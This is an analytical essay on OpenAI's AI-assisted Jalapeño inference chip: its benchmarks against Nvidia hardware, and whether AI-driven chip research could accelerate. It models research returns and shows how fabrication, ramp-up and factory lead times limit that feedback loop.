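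These gains are much larger than the ones in the circuits, and they arrived quickly. Within two months, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped the team get three outside or open models running well, although none had been in the original production plan. SemiAnalysis saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. It also reports that OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek R1's type of attention when it came to benchmark the model, and that Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers.

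Like AlphaEvolve's improvements to code for Google's TPUs, this is a software gain, but OpenAI planned the hardware around it. Jalapeño's cores fetch data before they need it, whereas other AI chips mostly leave the programmer to move data explicitly. Fetching early avoids some fixed delays but makes the chip's behaviour harder to predict. SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI could accept that because Codex can do the tedious work of finding the best kernel for each case. If so, AI influenced the architecture indirectly, by making it practical to use a chip that would have been very tedious for people to program. TechInsights, an analysis firm, is more cautious and calls the immature software a weak point.

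### How much of the speed came from AI

The best clue to how much time the models saved comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to a summary of Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, human experts had expected many of the models' suggestions, but about twenty would have taken the experts another month to find. Brockman credits the models with taking weeks off the schedule, which is useful but much less than nine to 15 months.

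AI probably saved time in other ways too. OpenAI says AI shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking. ServeTheHome reports that the team made major changes right up to the day it froze the circuit description. Engineers normally avoid late changes because they have to verify everything again. Being able to make them improves the chip without shortening the schedule, so counting months would miss some of the benefit.

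There are also several ordinary reasons why the project went quickly:

- Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, which Tom's Hardware offers as another explanation for the short cycle. OpenAI's own announcement credits Broadcom's expertise alongside its models.
- The early team included lead engineers from Google's TPU. Jalapeño's matrix engine belongs to the same family of designs, in which a model's weights stay put while data flows past them.
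- OpenAI started from a blank slate, so it didn't have to support old software.
- It spent a lot of money. SemiAnalysis, which is very enthusiastic about the chip and accepts that AI sped it up, says the budget, sensible decisions and a strong team made the result unsurprising.

Money can't be the whole explanation, because SemiAnalysis says Meta and Microsoft have tried for much longer to get their AI chip programmes going, without success. But that comparison doesn't show that AI was the reason either, because OpenAI differed from them in its people and its partner as well as its models. Futurum Group quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, as saying that using agents on hardware is much less straightforward than the usual software routine of writing code, compiling it and running tests.

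OpenAI's work with AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics processors (GPUs) for AI, is better evidence that its models can improve chip designs, because AMD's many experienced engineers had already optimised the parts of the flagship GPU that the models worked on. According to 凤凰网科技, the models rewrote the circuit descriptions and improved power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture. On blocks from AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were in single digits.

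Neither Broadcom's library nor a blank-slate design easily explains the AMD result. But "up to 14%" describes the best block, and OpenAI has not shown that a whole GPU gets 14% better. The evidence suggests that AI saved between several weeks and a few months on Jalapeño and made its arithmetic units about a tenth smaller. Nobody outside OpenAI can be much more precise, because nobody ran the same project without AI.

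Later chips should get more help from AI models. OpenAI tested several generations of its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. When it asked them to make PicoRV32 faster, allowing about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high on average as GPT-6 Astra. The models scored even higher when they designed a processor from a written specification, but OpenAI warns against reading too much into that, because a model working from scratch could leave out features such as performance counters. Both processors are also much smaller than Jalapeño. Even so, the models now available are far stronger than GPT-4o, which OpenAI used when the work began in early 2025, and OpenAI says its second-generation chip is well into development.

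### Jalapeño against Blackwell and Rubin

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark. SemiAnalysis, which runs the benchmark, watched the tests in OpenAI's lab. The table shows how much work each system did per kilowatt when serving as many tokens as possible, and its shortest time to finish a whole request.

| Model served | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's work per kilowatt | Time per request, Jalapeño vs Nvidia |
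|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 vs 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 vs 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 vs 5.31 seconds |

OpenAI also published much bigger ratios, but they aren't useful comparisons. On GPT-OSS, for example, Jalapeño did about 54 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB200 at the fastest speed the GB200 could offer one user. The GB200 reaches that speed only by serving one request at a time, so almost any faster system would show a very large advantage there.

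The ordinary ratios are impressive for a first chip, and in one respect they understate its performance. Many operators speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. Jalapeño doesn't do this yet. When OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 with speculative decoding on the GB300 only, Jalapeño still did 1.5 times as much work per kilowatt and answered 2.2 times as fast.

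SemiAnalysis gives some caveats. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and although SemiAnalysis saw the InferenceX runs in person, it didn't run the full set. The requests were single-turn, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. This workload is much easier to tune for than an agent working through a long task, and there are no results yet on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for such tasks. The three models are also a little behind the best open models.

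The power figures also need care because OpenAI divided each system's output by the rated power of its processors alone, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the Nvidia chips. A working system needs more power. A Jalapeño rack and the host rack beside it together draw roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts for each of the 128 chips. But Jalapeño also beat Blackwell in almost every scenario when SemiAnalysis compared them using all the power a data centre draws from the grid.

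The bigger problem is that Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin, not Blackwell. Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and uses the same generation of memory. It was starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples. A Rubin rack delivers 5.4 times the throughput per megawatt that a GB200 rack did at a similarly early stage of its software. Jalapeño beat Rubin's published July results per megawatt, even though Rubin was using speculative decoding, and roughly matched them per dollar.

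Jalapeño is cheaper partly because OpenAI pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's, which is higher. Much of the performance advantage seems to come from the architecture, which gives each group of cores its own nearby slice of memory, so moving data takes less time and power. OpenAI attributes this to designing the chip and the models together, and has not said that AI came up with the layout.

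Nvidia will also keep improving the software for Rubin, as OpenAI will for Jalapeño. Most Jalapeño chips will arrive late in 2027, so they will have to compete with whatever Nvidia is selling by then. On present evidence, Jalapeño is about as good as the best chip OpenAI's rivals can buy and somewhat better per watt, but it will be available in quantity about a year later.

### What OpenAI still needs from others

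OpenAI still relies on Nvidia for training. TechInsights mentions a partnership between the two that may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. Jalapeño could free up electricity for that training. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI is constrained more by data-centre power than by money or floor space. Moving a workload to a chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt would free about a third of the power the workload used, which OpenAI could use to run more training chips, if it could get them. TechInsights adds that having its own chip gives OpenAI more negotiating leverage with Nvidia.

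In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), calls the company's flywheel a "compounding advantage". But the essay also lists Microsoft, Nvidia, AWS, AMD, Cerebras, CoreWeave and Oracle among the companies OpenAI still relies on. Most of them also supply other labs.

Jalapeño is only partly OpenAI's work. TSMC manufactures the chip, Broadcom handles its silicon implementation, and Celestica works on the racks. Broadcom also supplies the Tomahawk 6 switch chips that connect the processors, AMD supplies the host processors, and Samsung probably supplies the memory. OpenAI has kept the chip for its own use so far but hasn't ruled out a wider release, according to Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*.

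According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, or about 80,000 chips at 160 kilowatts per pair of racks. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy a hundred times that capacity, ten gigawatts of custom chips, between 2026 and 2029.

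## Whether better chips lead to ever faster chip progress

OpenAI's models made Jalapeño's arithmetic units about a tenth smaller, and OpenAI now has much stronger models to help design the next chip. If that chip is better, the company can run more AI on it and use the extra AI to help design the one after. But engineers find the easy improvements first, so each improvement tends to take more research than the last. This cycle speeds up only if the amount of research AIs can do grows faster than the amount each improvement requires.

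### The returns model

Economists have a simple model for this kind of contest. It relates the efficiency of chips, measured in calculations per dollar, to all the research that people have ever done on them:

efficiency = constant × (total research effort)<sup>r</sup>

The model uses total effort because each new chip builds on everything engineers already know. The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) applies the model to AI.

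Suppose AI does all the research, spending on chips stays constant, and every new design turns into working chips at once. Doubling chip efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the same budget can run. Each time total research effort so far doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2<sup>r</sup>, and research speeds up by the same factor. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, so it takes 2 ÷ 2<sup>r</sup> times as long as the last one. Successive doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1, get slower if r is below 1, and take the same time if r is exactly 1.

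In the example below, past research adds up to 100 units and AI initially does 50 units a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the chips improve only at the end of each round.

| Round | Research needed | Units per year if r = 2 | Time if r = 2 | Units per year if r = 0.5 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 2 years | 50 | 2 years |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 1 year | 71 | 2.8 years |
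| 3 | 400 | 800 | 6 months | 100 | 4 years |

If r is 2, chips become 64 times as efficient in three and a half years, but if r is 0.5, they become only 2.8 times as efficient in almost nine years. The AI gets faster in both cases, but when r is 0.5, the work gets harder more quickly than the AI speeds up.

### Forethought's estimate of r

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start with an r of about five, which covers all spending on hardware research. Some of that spending goes to equipment, and AI would supply only the thinking. They assume thinking makes up 60% of the total, so they reduce r to about three. They then double it to six, because a lab with better chips can train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it. They cut it to about four because the easy improvements are running out. They say it should be somewhat lower still, because experts think today's chip technology is approaching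 its limits.

The doubling from three to six is probably the weakest step. It relies on Davidson's earlier estimate that doubling a model's training compute makes each calculation the model later performs at least twice as useful. Without that step, the same reductions would leave r at about two.

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the chip technology loop accelerates by itself at roughly 65%. The probability is not higher, despite an r of four, because that estimate of r could be badly wrong. For example, extra intelligence won't help researchers much if they are mostly waiting for something other than ideas. The 65% does not account for regulation and other human obstacles.

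The software loop can help the chip loop pass the threshold. Better software and better chips each increase the supply of AI researchers for both kinds of work, so the two values of r add together. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, the total of 1.2 would be enough for the combined loop to accelerate, even though neither loop would accelerate alone. Davidson and colleagues give the combination a 75% chance of accelerating.

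### Where the figure of five comes from

The figure of five comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which forecasts how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of the economy's mental work to AI that can do all of it. Davidson calculated it by dividing the growth rate of calculations per dollar by the growth rate of total research spending.

| Period | Growth in calculations per dollar | Growth in total research | r |
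|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The percentages are continuously compounded, so 28% means a rise of about 32% over a year. The spending figures are adjusted for inflation and cover all semiconductor research. Davidson took the efficiency figures in the first three rows from Bio Anchors, an earlier AI forecast. The last row uses Epoch AI's data on graphics processors and matches the trend in its *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, a doubling every 2.46 years.

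The table shows returns falling from about seven before 2008 to between four and five since. The estimate also depends on whose research is counted. Davidson compares progress in graphics processors with spending by the whole semiconductor industry, but the *Takeoff speeds report* notes that Nvidia's own research spending grew by 14% a year between 2005 and 2021. If the research behind graphics processors grew that fast, r would be two. That is probably too pessimistic, since Nvidia also benefited from research at TSMC, which grew much more slowly.

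More recent prices are inconclusive. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, which would imply an r of about seven if research had kept growing at 5.4%. But companies have invested heavily in AI chips over that period, so research on them has almost certainly grown faster than that.

The method also attributes the entire fall in chip costs to research, even the part that has other causes. For instance, foundries make more chips than they used to, which lowers the cost of each one. Removing such effects would lower r, though r would have to fall a long way from five to reach one.

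### Why Moore's law seems to point both ways

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that sustaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and concluded that research productivity has fallen sharply. Davidson's spending figures come from the same paper, even though its conclusion sounds like evidence against an accelerating loop.

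The two readings are compatible. An 18-fold increase in research effort is slightly more than four doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on Bloom and colleagues' work, counts about 25 doublings of density over roughly the same period. That is about six doublings of density for each doubling of effort, which is close to Davidson's figure.

If r is six, each doubling of density takes about 12% more research than the one before (a factor of 2<sup>1/6</sup>). Over 25 doublings, that compounds to an 18-fold increase. The industry had to hire people to do the extra research, and the supply of people doesn't grow when chips improve. If AI does the research, doubling chip efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same money can run. The next doubling then needs only 12% more research but has twice as many researchers, so the loop can accelerate even if ideas get much harder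 to find.

Equitable Growth argued that the rise in researchers was unsurprising, because going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far bigger step in absolute terms than the first doubling. That may be fair, but a feedback loop depends on whether a given percentage rise in research produces a larger percentage rise in efficiency, and for 50 years it has.

The loop would work as this calculation suggests only if AI could replace everything that produced those 25 doublings. Chip companies hired more people to think, but they also bought more test wafers, measuring instruments and experimental machines. No company has ever multiplied the thinking by 18 while keeping the equipment fixed, so the historical data can't show how well that would work.

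### How much room is left

However high r is, it must fall as chips approach physical limits. Forethought measures the remaining room for improvement in calculations per joule of energy. This is a reasonable guide for labs that are short of electricity, though it is not quite the same as calculations per dollar, since a chip can become cheaper without using less power.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that today's silicon technology could become 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses 200 times as its central estimate.

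For the more distant future, it uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. A calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a chip could do at most 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10<sup>13</sup>, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better.

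If r is five, each doubling of total research would make chips 32 times as efficient, so about one and a half doublings would use up the first two orders of magnitude (the factor of 200). In practice r would fall along the way, as Davidson's model assumes. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres. The other four orders of magnitude would require new kinds of hardware, and probably new machines to make it. If the loop started tomorrow, there might be only a round or two of fast progress before AI had to invent a replacement for the technology it was improving.

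### Waiting for experiments

The strongest reason to doubt the loop is that AI can't replace physical experiments with reasoning. To improve a process node, engineers change one of many hundreds of manufacturing steps, run wafers through the fab, measure the defects and try again. The steps affect one another in ways nobody fully understands, so a small change early on can ruin a layer that the fab adds weeks later. Some faults appear only when the fab starts making chips in large numbers. AI could analyse the results in minutes, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. It would also lack much of the specialists' unwritten know-how.

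Suppose thinking takes 60% of the time in a research project and experiments take the other 40%. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would still take 40% as long as before, so research would go only 2.5 times as fast. Davidson and colleagues instead multiply five by the same 0.6 to get three, making the much more optimistic assumption that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. This is reasonable for a modest increase in thinking, but much less so for a thousandfold one.

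Davidson's earlier model does limit how much AI alone can speed up hardware research. In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson estimates that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would speed it up about 100-fold, and calls this a "wild guess".

How much the loop speeds up chip progress depends heavily on whether the maximum speed of research is closer to 2.5 or 100 times its past speed. From 2006 to 2022, a year of research added about 5.4% to the cumulative total. With an r of five, chips would take about 14 years to become 200 times as efficient at 2.5 times that speed, and about four months at 100 times, ignoring the time needed to manufacture the chips. The historical trend for graphics processors, which includes steadily growing research budgets, would take 19 years. In either case, progress stops accelerating once research reaches its maximum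 speed, because a fixed amount of work each year adds an ever smaller percentage to a growing total.

People who expect a fast loop reply that AI could need fewer experiments. It could choose the most informative ones, notice patterns that engineers miss, or replace some wafers with simulations. If AI learned as much from half as many wafers, the maximum speed-up in the example would rise from 2.5 to 5. If it needed only a tenth as many, the maximum would be 25.

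Foundries are already moving in this direction by calculating mask shapes and material properties faster. But engineers can simulate only the effects they understand, and they often learn about the others from failed wafers. The strongest evidence for a fast loop would be a foundry bringing a new node into production with far fewer test wafers than usual, but no foundry has publicly reported doing this.

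A sudden increase in AI researchers might also produce less progress than the same effort spread over decades. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that doubling research spending in a single year less than doubles progress, because some research has to happen in sequence. But AI agents could share results instantly, while human teams at competing companies share them slowly or not at all.

### The research a lab can do itself

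This objection mostly doesn't apply to circuit design. Software can check most of a design, so AI gets feedback without waiting for a fab. A lab can also do the work itself, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño, whereas foundries and ASML do the process and lithography research. Forethought adds that a foundry can often start printing a new design immediately, without installing new machines.

But the estimates of r cover the whole industry. To judge a loop that one lab could run in private, we need to know how much past progress came from design. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the progress to higher transistor counts, other improvements in manufacturing, and designs specialised for AI, but does not give the contribution of each.

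According to Epoch AI's price data, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. It has roughly 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much per dollar. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and each GB300 processor has 208 billion, nearly 14 times as many, so performance per transistor rose about 15-fold. By this rough estimate, more transistors and more performance from each one each account for about half of the 200-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

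Most of the first half came from suppliers. TSMC shrank the transistors, and its advanced packaging let Nvidia join two large dies into one processor. The second half came mainly from design, although newer transistors also switch faster. Part of the second half was a one-time gain from adding dedicated circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, which the P100 lacked.

The newest generation shows how much chips can improve without a new node. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell and its predecessor, the H100, use closely related versions of the same TSMC process, so smaller transistors can't explain the jump. Packaging also contributed, so the gain was not entirely due to Nvidia's designers.

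Profit margins distort these comparisons too. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Google pays close to manufacturing cost while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. A lab can make a similar saving by designing its own chip, but only once, so the saving can't make chip progress keep accelerating.

If design supplied half of past progress, and design research grew as fast as the rest, the r of five for the whole industry becomes 2.5 for design alone. Sequoia Capital estimates that labour is about 60% of the cost of a design, which reduces r to 1.5. Forethought's remaining adjustments, for more capable AI and for falling returns, raise it to about two. Without the disputed adjustment for more capable AI, r is one, exactly at the threshold. If the calculation starts from two instead of five, based on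 Nvidia's own research spending, r ends up below one with or without that adjustment.

A lab working alone would face two further problems. To double the total research on chip design, its AI would have to do as much new work as the entire industry has ever done. The lab would also have less room to improve, because part of the 200-fold gain still available from silicon depends on better transistors. Forethought's 65% estimate therefore applies to a loop that includes TSMC's and ASML's research. The chance that a lab's private design loop would accelerate by itself is lower, probably below 50%.

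## How long a finished design takes to become working compute

Jalapeño took seven months to go from tape-out to a working sample and needs about two years to reach a large supply. In the meantime, the lab gets almost no extra compute from a new design, however quickly an AI finishes it. The returns model left out this delay.

### From tape-out to a working sample

The first step is making the masks. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, mask makers reported in 2017 that a mask for a 10- or 7-nanometre chip took nearly 12 days on average, compared with six for a 28-nanometre chip. A set for the 7-nanometre class contained 76 masks. Semiconductor Engineering reported that the average was still 11 days in 2019. Masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light probably take longer. In a 2022 survey reported by Semiconductor Digest, 70% of experts expected EUV masks in 2024 to take longer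 to make than the best masks of the older kind. But a mask shop can work on many masks at once, and the fab can start on the bottom layers before the top masks are ready, so this step adds weeks rather than months.

Processing the wafers takes much longer, because the fab builds each chip from the bottom up, with the transistors first and many layers of wiring on top. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film, print and etch the pattern, clean the wafer and measure the result. Some layers also need heating in a furnace or polishing flat. Each step works on the surface left by the previous one, so the steps on a given wafer must happen one after another. With 76 masks, a wafer that spent 90 days in the fab would average about 28 hours per mask.

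More thinking doesn't speed up most of these steps. How fast a film grows, or a gas etches it, depends on temperature, pressure and chemistry. Engineers can raise the temperature, but too much heat damages the transistors already on the wafer.

Wafers generally take longer to make on newer processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*, discussing the 2-nanometre process, says a wafer spends "well over three months" in a modern fab. According to SemiAnalysis, the original 3-nanometre process used extreme ultraviolet light for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as the 5-nanometre process. When TSMC started 3-nanometre production three to four months later than expected, SemiAnalysis calculated that the first wafers would ship about six months late, because each wafer also took longer to make. That implies an extra two to three months in the fab, so if a 5-nanometre wafer took about three months, an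 early 3-nanometre wafer took five or six.

Packaging and testing come next. Companies rarely publish how long these steps take, but Jalapeño gives an upper limit. If masks took two weeks of its seven months and wafers took at least three months, at most three and a half months were left for packaging, testing and getting the first models to run.

### From a sample to a large supply

If the samples have a serious fault, engineers correct the design and send it through the same steps again. A foundry can save some time by keeping a few wafers with finished transistors but no wiring. If the fault is in the wiring, only the upper layers need new masks, and the foundry can finish the wafers it kept. Even so, a correction can easily add half a year.

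C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January that once a product on an advanced process is approved, ramping up production takes another one to two years (TSMC, 2026). During the ramp, the foundry assigns more machines to the chip and improves its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work.

Output from a new chipmaking process grows slowly at first. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but two quarters later it brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for the 3-nanometre family, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In August, TSMC planned to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). By late September it was aiming for 120,000 a month by the end of the year, according to Le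 Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026). If TSMC meets that target, the ramp will have taken about a year. A new chip on a process that already runs at full scale could ramp faster if the foundry has spare capacity.

Finally, someone has to install and power the chips. If a data centre has the electricity and cooling ready, this probably takes weeks. If not, it can take longer than all the other steps together. A lab can avoid much of this wait by replacing old chips in a data centre it already has. Cloud companies told Wei that they had started work on their power supplies five to six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. But they were also asking TSMC for more silicon, so they had a reason to play down other shortages.

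| Step after tape-out | Rough duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Two weeks or more | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Wafer processing at 3 or 2 nanometres | Three and a half to six months | Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis |
| Packaging and testing | One to three months | Estimate from Jalapeño |
| Corrected version, if needed | Five to nine months | The three steps above, repeated |
| Volume ramp | One to two years | TSMC |
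| Installation | Probably weeks if power is ready, otherwise up to several years | TSMC for power planning |

If the chip needs no correction, the steps through the end of the ramp take 17 to 34 months in total. Jalapeño's two years is near the middle of that range, even though OpenAI ordered a revised version. OpenAI could overlap some steps, since TSMC can start on the revised chip while engineers are still testing the old one.

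### New nodes, machines and factories

All of this assumes that the process, the machines and the factory already exist. If AI invents a better way to make transistors, the wait is far longer. In July, Wei said that a technology such as A14, the node after 2 nanometres, now takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and ramp up. TSMC plans to begin risk production of A14 (trial runs before the process is fully proven) in 2027 and volume production in 2028. At that pace, an entirely new node started today would reach volume production between about 2031 and 2033.

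The 3-nanometre generation shows roughly how long the last part of that wait can be. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility* (2022), the improved version, N3E, was expected to start risk production in mid-2022 and volume production in mid-2023, with chips on sale a few months later. Customers have to start much earlier because, according to Tom's Hardware, they need two to three years to learn how to design a complex chip on a new process.

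A new node also brings fairly modest gains for the wait. A14 chips will arrive roughly three years after the 2-nanometre process entered production. They will run 10–15% faster than 2-nanometre chips at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed, which means about 33–43% more work per watt. A chip company that wants to double performance with each generation has to get the rest from design, packaging and memory.

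New nodes also need machines, and ASML takes roughly 12 to 18 months to fill an order for one of its EUV machines. Assembling a machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab. Increasing the number of machines made per year takes even longer, because ASML's suppliers have to expand too. On TSMC's July call, an analyst mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC says it works with its toolmakers well in advance and doesn't expect them to hold up its plans.

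Building a new factory takes the longest. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to ramp up. TSMC's board approved a 2-nanometre fab in Taiwan in early 2022. Tom's Hardware expected the building to be complete by mid-2023, the equipment to be ready in the second half of 2024, and volume production to begin in late 2025. TSMC did start 2-nanometre production in late 2025, nearly four years after the approval.

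TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026. It planned to install the machines that year and begin volume production in the second half of 2027, so a completed building still needs one and a half to two years of work before volume production. In January, TSMC was also still applying for the permits it needed to start its fourth fab there. The newest processes also reach the United States late, because TSMC prefers to ramp them up in Taiwan, close to its research teams. The second Arizona fab will start making 3-nanometre chips almost five years after Taiwan did.

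Even a very large budget takes years to increase chip output. In January, TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, and it has since raised that to $60–64 billion. Wei said the original sum would add almost nothing to output in 2026, a little in 2027, and most in 2028 and 2029. Converting an old fab is quicker. According to Global Semi Research, TSMC aimed to add 25,000 3-nanometre wafers a month at one of its Taiwanese fabs within a year, using the clean rooms and workers already there.

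### How the delay limits progress

A simple formula shows how much a faster design process can achieve by itself. Suppose each chip generation multiplies performance by M, design takes D months, and everything after it takes P months. If a company starts each generation only when the last one is in use, then:

growth per year = M<sup>12 ÷ (D + P)</sup> − 1

Suppose each generation doubles performance and takes 48 months, with 24 for design and 24 for everything else. Performance then grows by 19% a year, because 2<sup>12 ÷ 48</sup> is 1.19. The table shows how shortening either part changes that rate.

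| Design (months) | After design (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 19% |
| 9 | 24 | 29% |
| 0 | 24 | 41% |
| 24 | 12 | 26% |
| 9 | 12 | 49% |
| 0 | 12 | 100% |

These inputs are invented, although 24 months after tape-out is close to Jalapeño's figure and nine months of design matches what OpenAI reports. With those two numbers, progress is 29% a year. An AI that designed chips instantly would raise this only to 41%, because fabrication, ramp-up and installation would still take two years.

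After that, a lab can gain more only by shortening those later steps or by making each generation better. If design takes nine months and the rest takes 24, making each generation three times as good as the last, instead of twice as good, raises annual growth from 29% to 49%. Halving the time after design has the same effect. AI that finds much better designs could therefore help as much as AI that speeds up the factory, though tripling performance with every generation would be extremely hard.

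### Developing several generations at once

Real AI chips have improved faster than most rows of the table suggest. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. One reason is that chip companies develop several generations at once, while the formula assumes they develop one at a time.

Suppose a company has four teams and starts a new chip every January, and each chip takes four years from first plan to large-scale use. Once the first arrives, the company gets a new chip every year. If each is 41% better than the last, performance grows by 41% a year, even though each chip still takes four years.

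The feedback from one chip to the next is still slow. A chip begun in January 2027 reaches large-scale use in January 2031. By then the chips begun in 2028, 2029 and 2030 are well under way, so the first chip that can benefit fully from it is the one begun in 2031, which reaches large-scale use in 2035. More teams would bring chips out more often, but each chip would still take four years to reach large-scale use.

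Engineers can learn some lessons sooner. Simulations teach them a lot, and the first samples teach them more, in time to improve designs that aren't finished yet. OpenAI's second chip was well into development before the company had deployed its first. But the chip technology loop also depends on better chips running more AI, and that has to wait for volume production because a few samples in a laboratory add very little compute.

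The delay can hide an accelerating loop for years. In the earlier example with an r of 2, AI made chips 64 times as efficient in three and a half years, in rounds that took two years, one year and six months. Suppose instead that each design takes two years to reach the lab's data centres, and the AI keeps researching on its old chips until the new ones arrive. The three rounds then take two years, two and a half years, and two years. The AI finishes the final design after six and a half years, and the lab gets the chips after eight and a half. Progress barely seems to accelerate over these three rounds, even though the returns to research are as high as before.

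### The software loop is quicker

A lab can use better software much sooner. Forethought estimates that the main delay in the software loop is about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model, take much less time.

A lab could therefore complete eight three-month training runs in the two years between a chip's tape-out and its large-scale use. If software improvements made each model 9% more efficient than the last, efficiency would double over the eight runs, matching the gain from the new chip in the example. The software gains would also start after the first three months, while nearly all of the chip's gain would come at the end of the two years.

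A lab trying to outrun its rivals within a year would have to rely almost entirely on better software and on chips that already exist or are in production. New chip designs would matter more in a contest lasting several years. They could also help if the lab had started on them well before its software lead appeared.

### What better AI could shorten

AI could save the most time on steps slowed by waiting, mistakes or poor planning. Wafers spend much of their time in the fab queuing for machines, and a foundry can send an urgent batch to the front of each queue. If a wafer took four months and spent half that time queuing, a batch that never had to wait would take two months. This works well for samples, but a foundry can't give every batch priority, because moving one forward delays others. AI could shorten the queues for everyone by scheduling the machines better.

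Better checking could save five to nine months whenever it prevented a second manufacturing run. Better yields would shorten the ramp. If AI raised the share of working chips on a wafer from 60% to 80%, the same fab would produce a third more working chips without new machines. AI could also help new fabs open sooner by planning construction, preparing permit applications and training technicians.

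AI has brought only small gains inside TSMC's fabs so far. In January, Wei said it had improved their productivity by 1% or 2%. That is worth a lot to a company of TSMC's size, and far better AI could do more, but it is a much smaller gain than halving the time it takes to process a wafer.

Chip designers can be much more optimistic. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (Chen, 2026), an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent argues that development cycles could shrink to a third of their present length, with many projects taking six to nine months. Chen reports that design problems that once took weeks to fix now often take days, and that some teams are moving towards test-chip turnarounds of days instead of months.

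Performance growth depends on whether the whole cycle shrinks or only the design stage. If the whole 48-month cycle in the example fell to a third, or 16 months, performance would grow by 68% a year. If only the design stage shrank, to between six and nine months, growth would be 29–32% a year. Chen's evidence better fits a cut in design time alone. A wafer on a leading process spends more than three months in the fab, so teams that get results in days are probably using reconfigurable chips or some other small-scale substitute. Chen also expects faster design to expose production limits sooner, and lists secure manufacturing capacity among the things chip companies will compete on.

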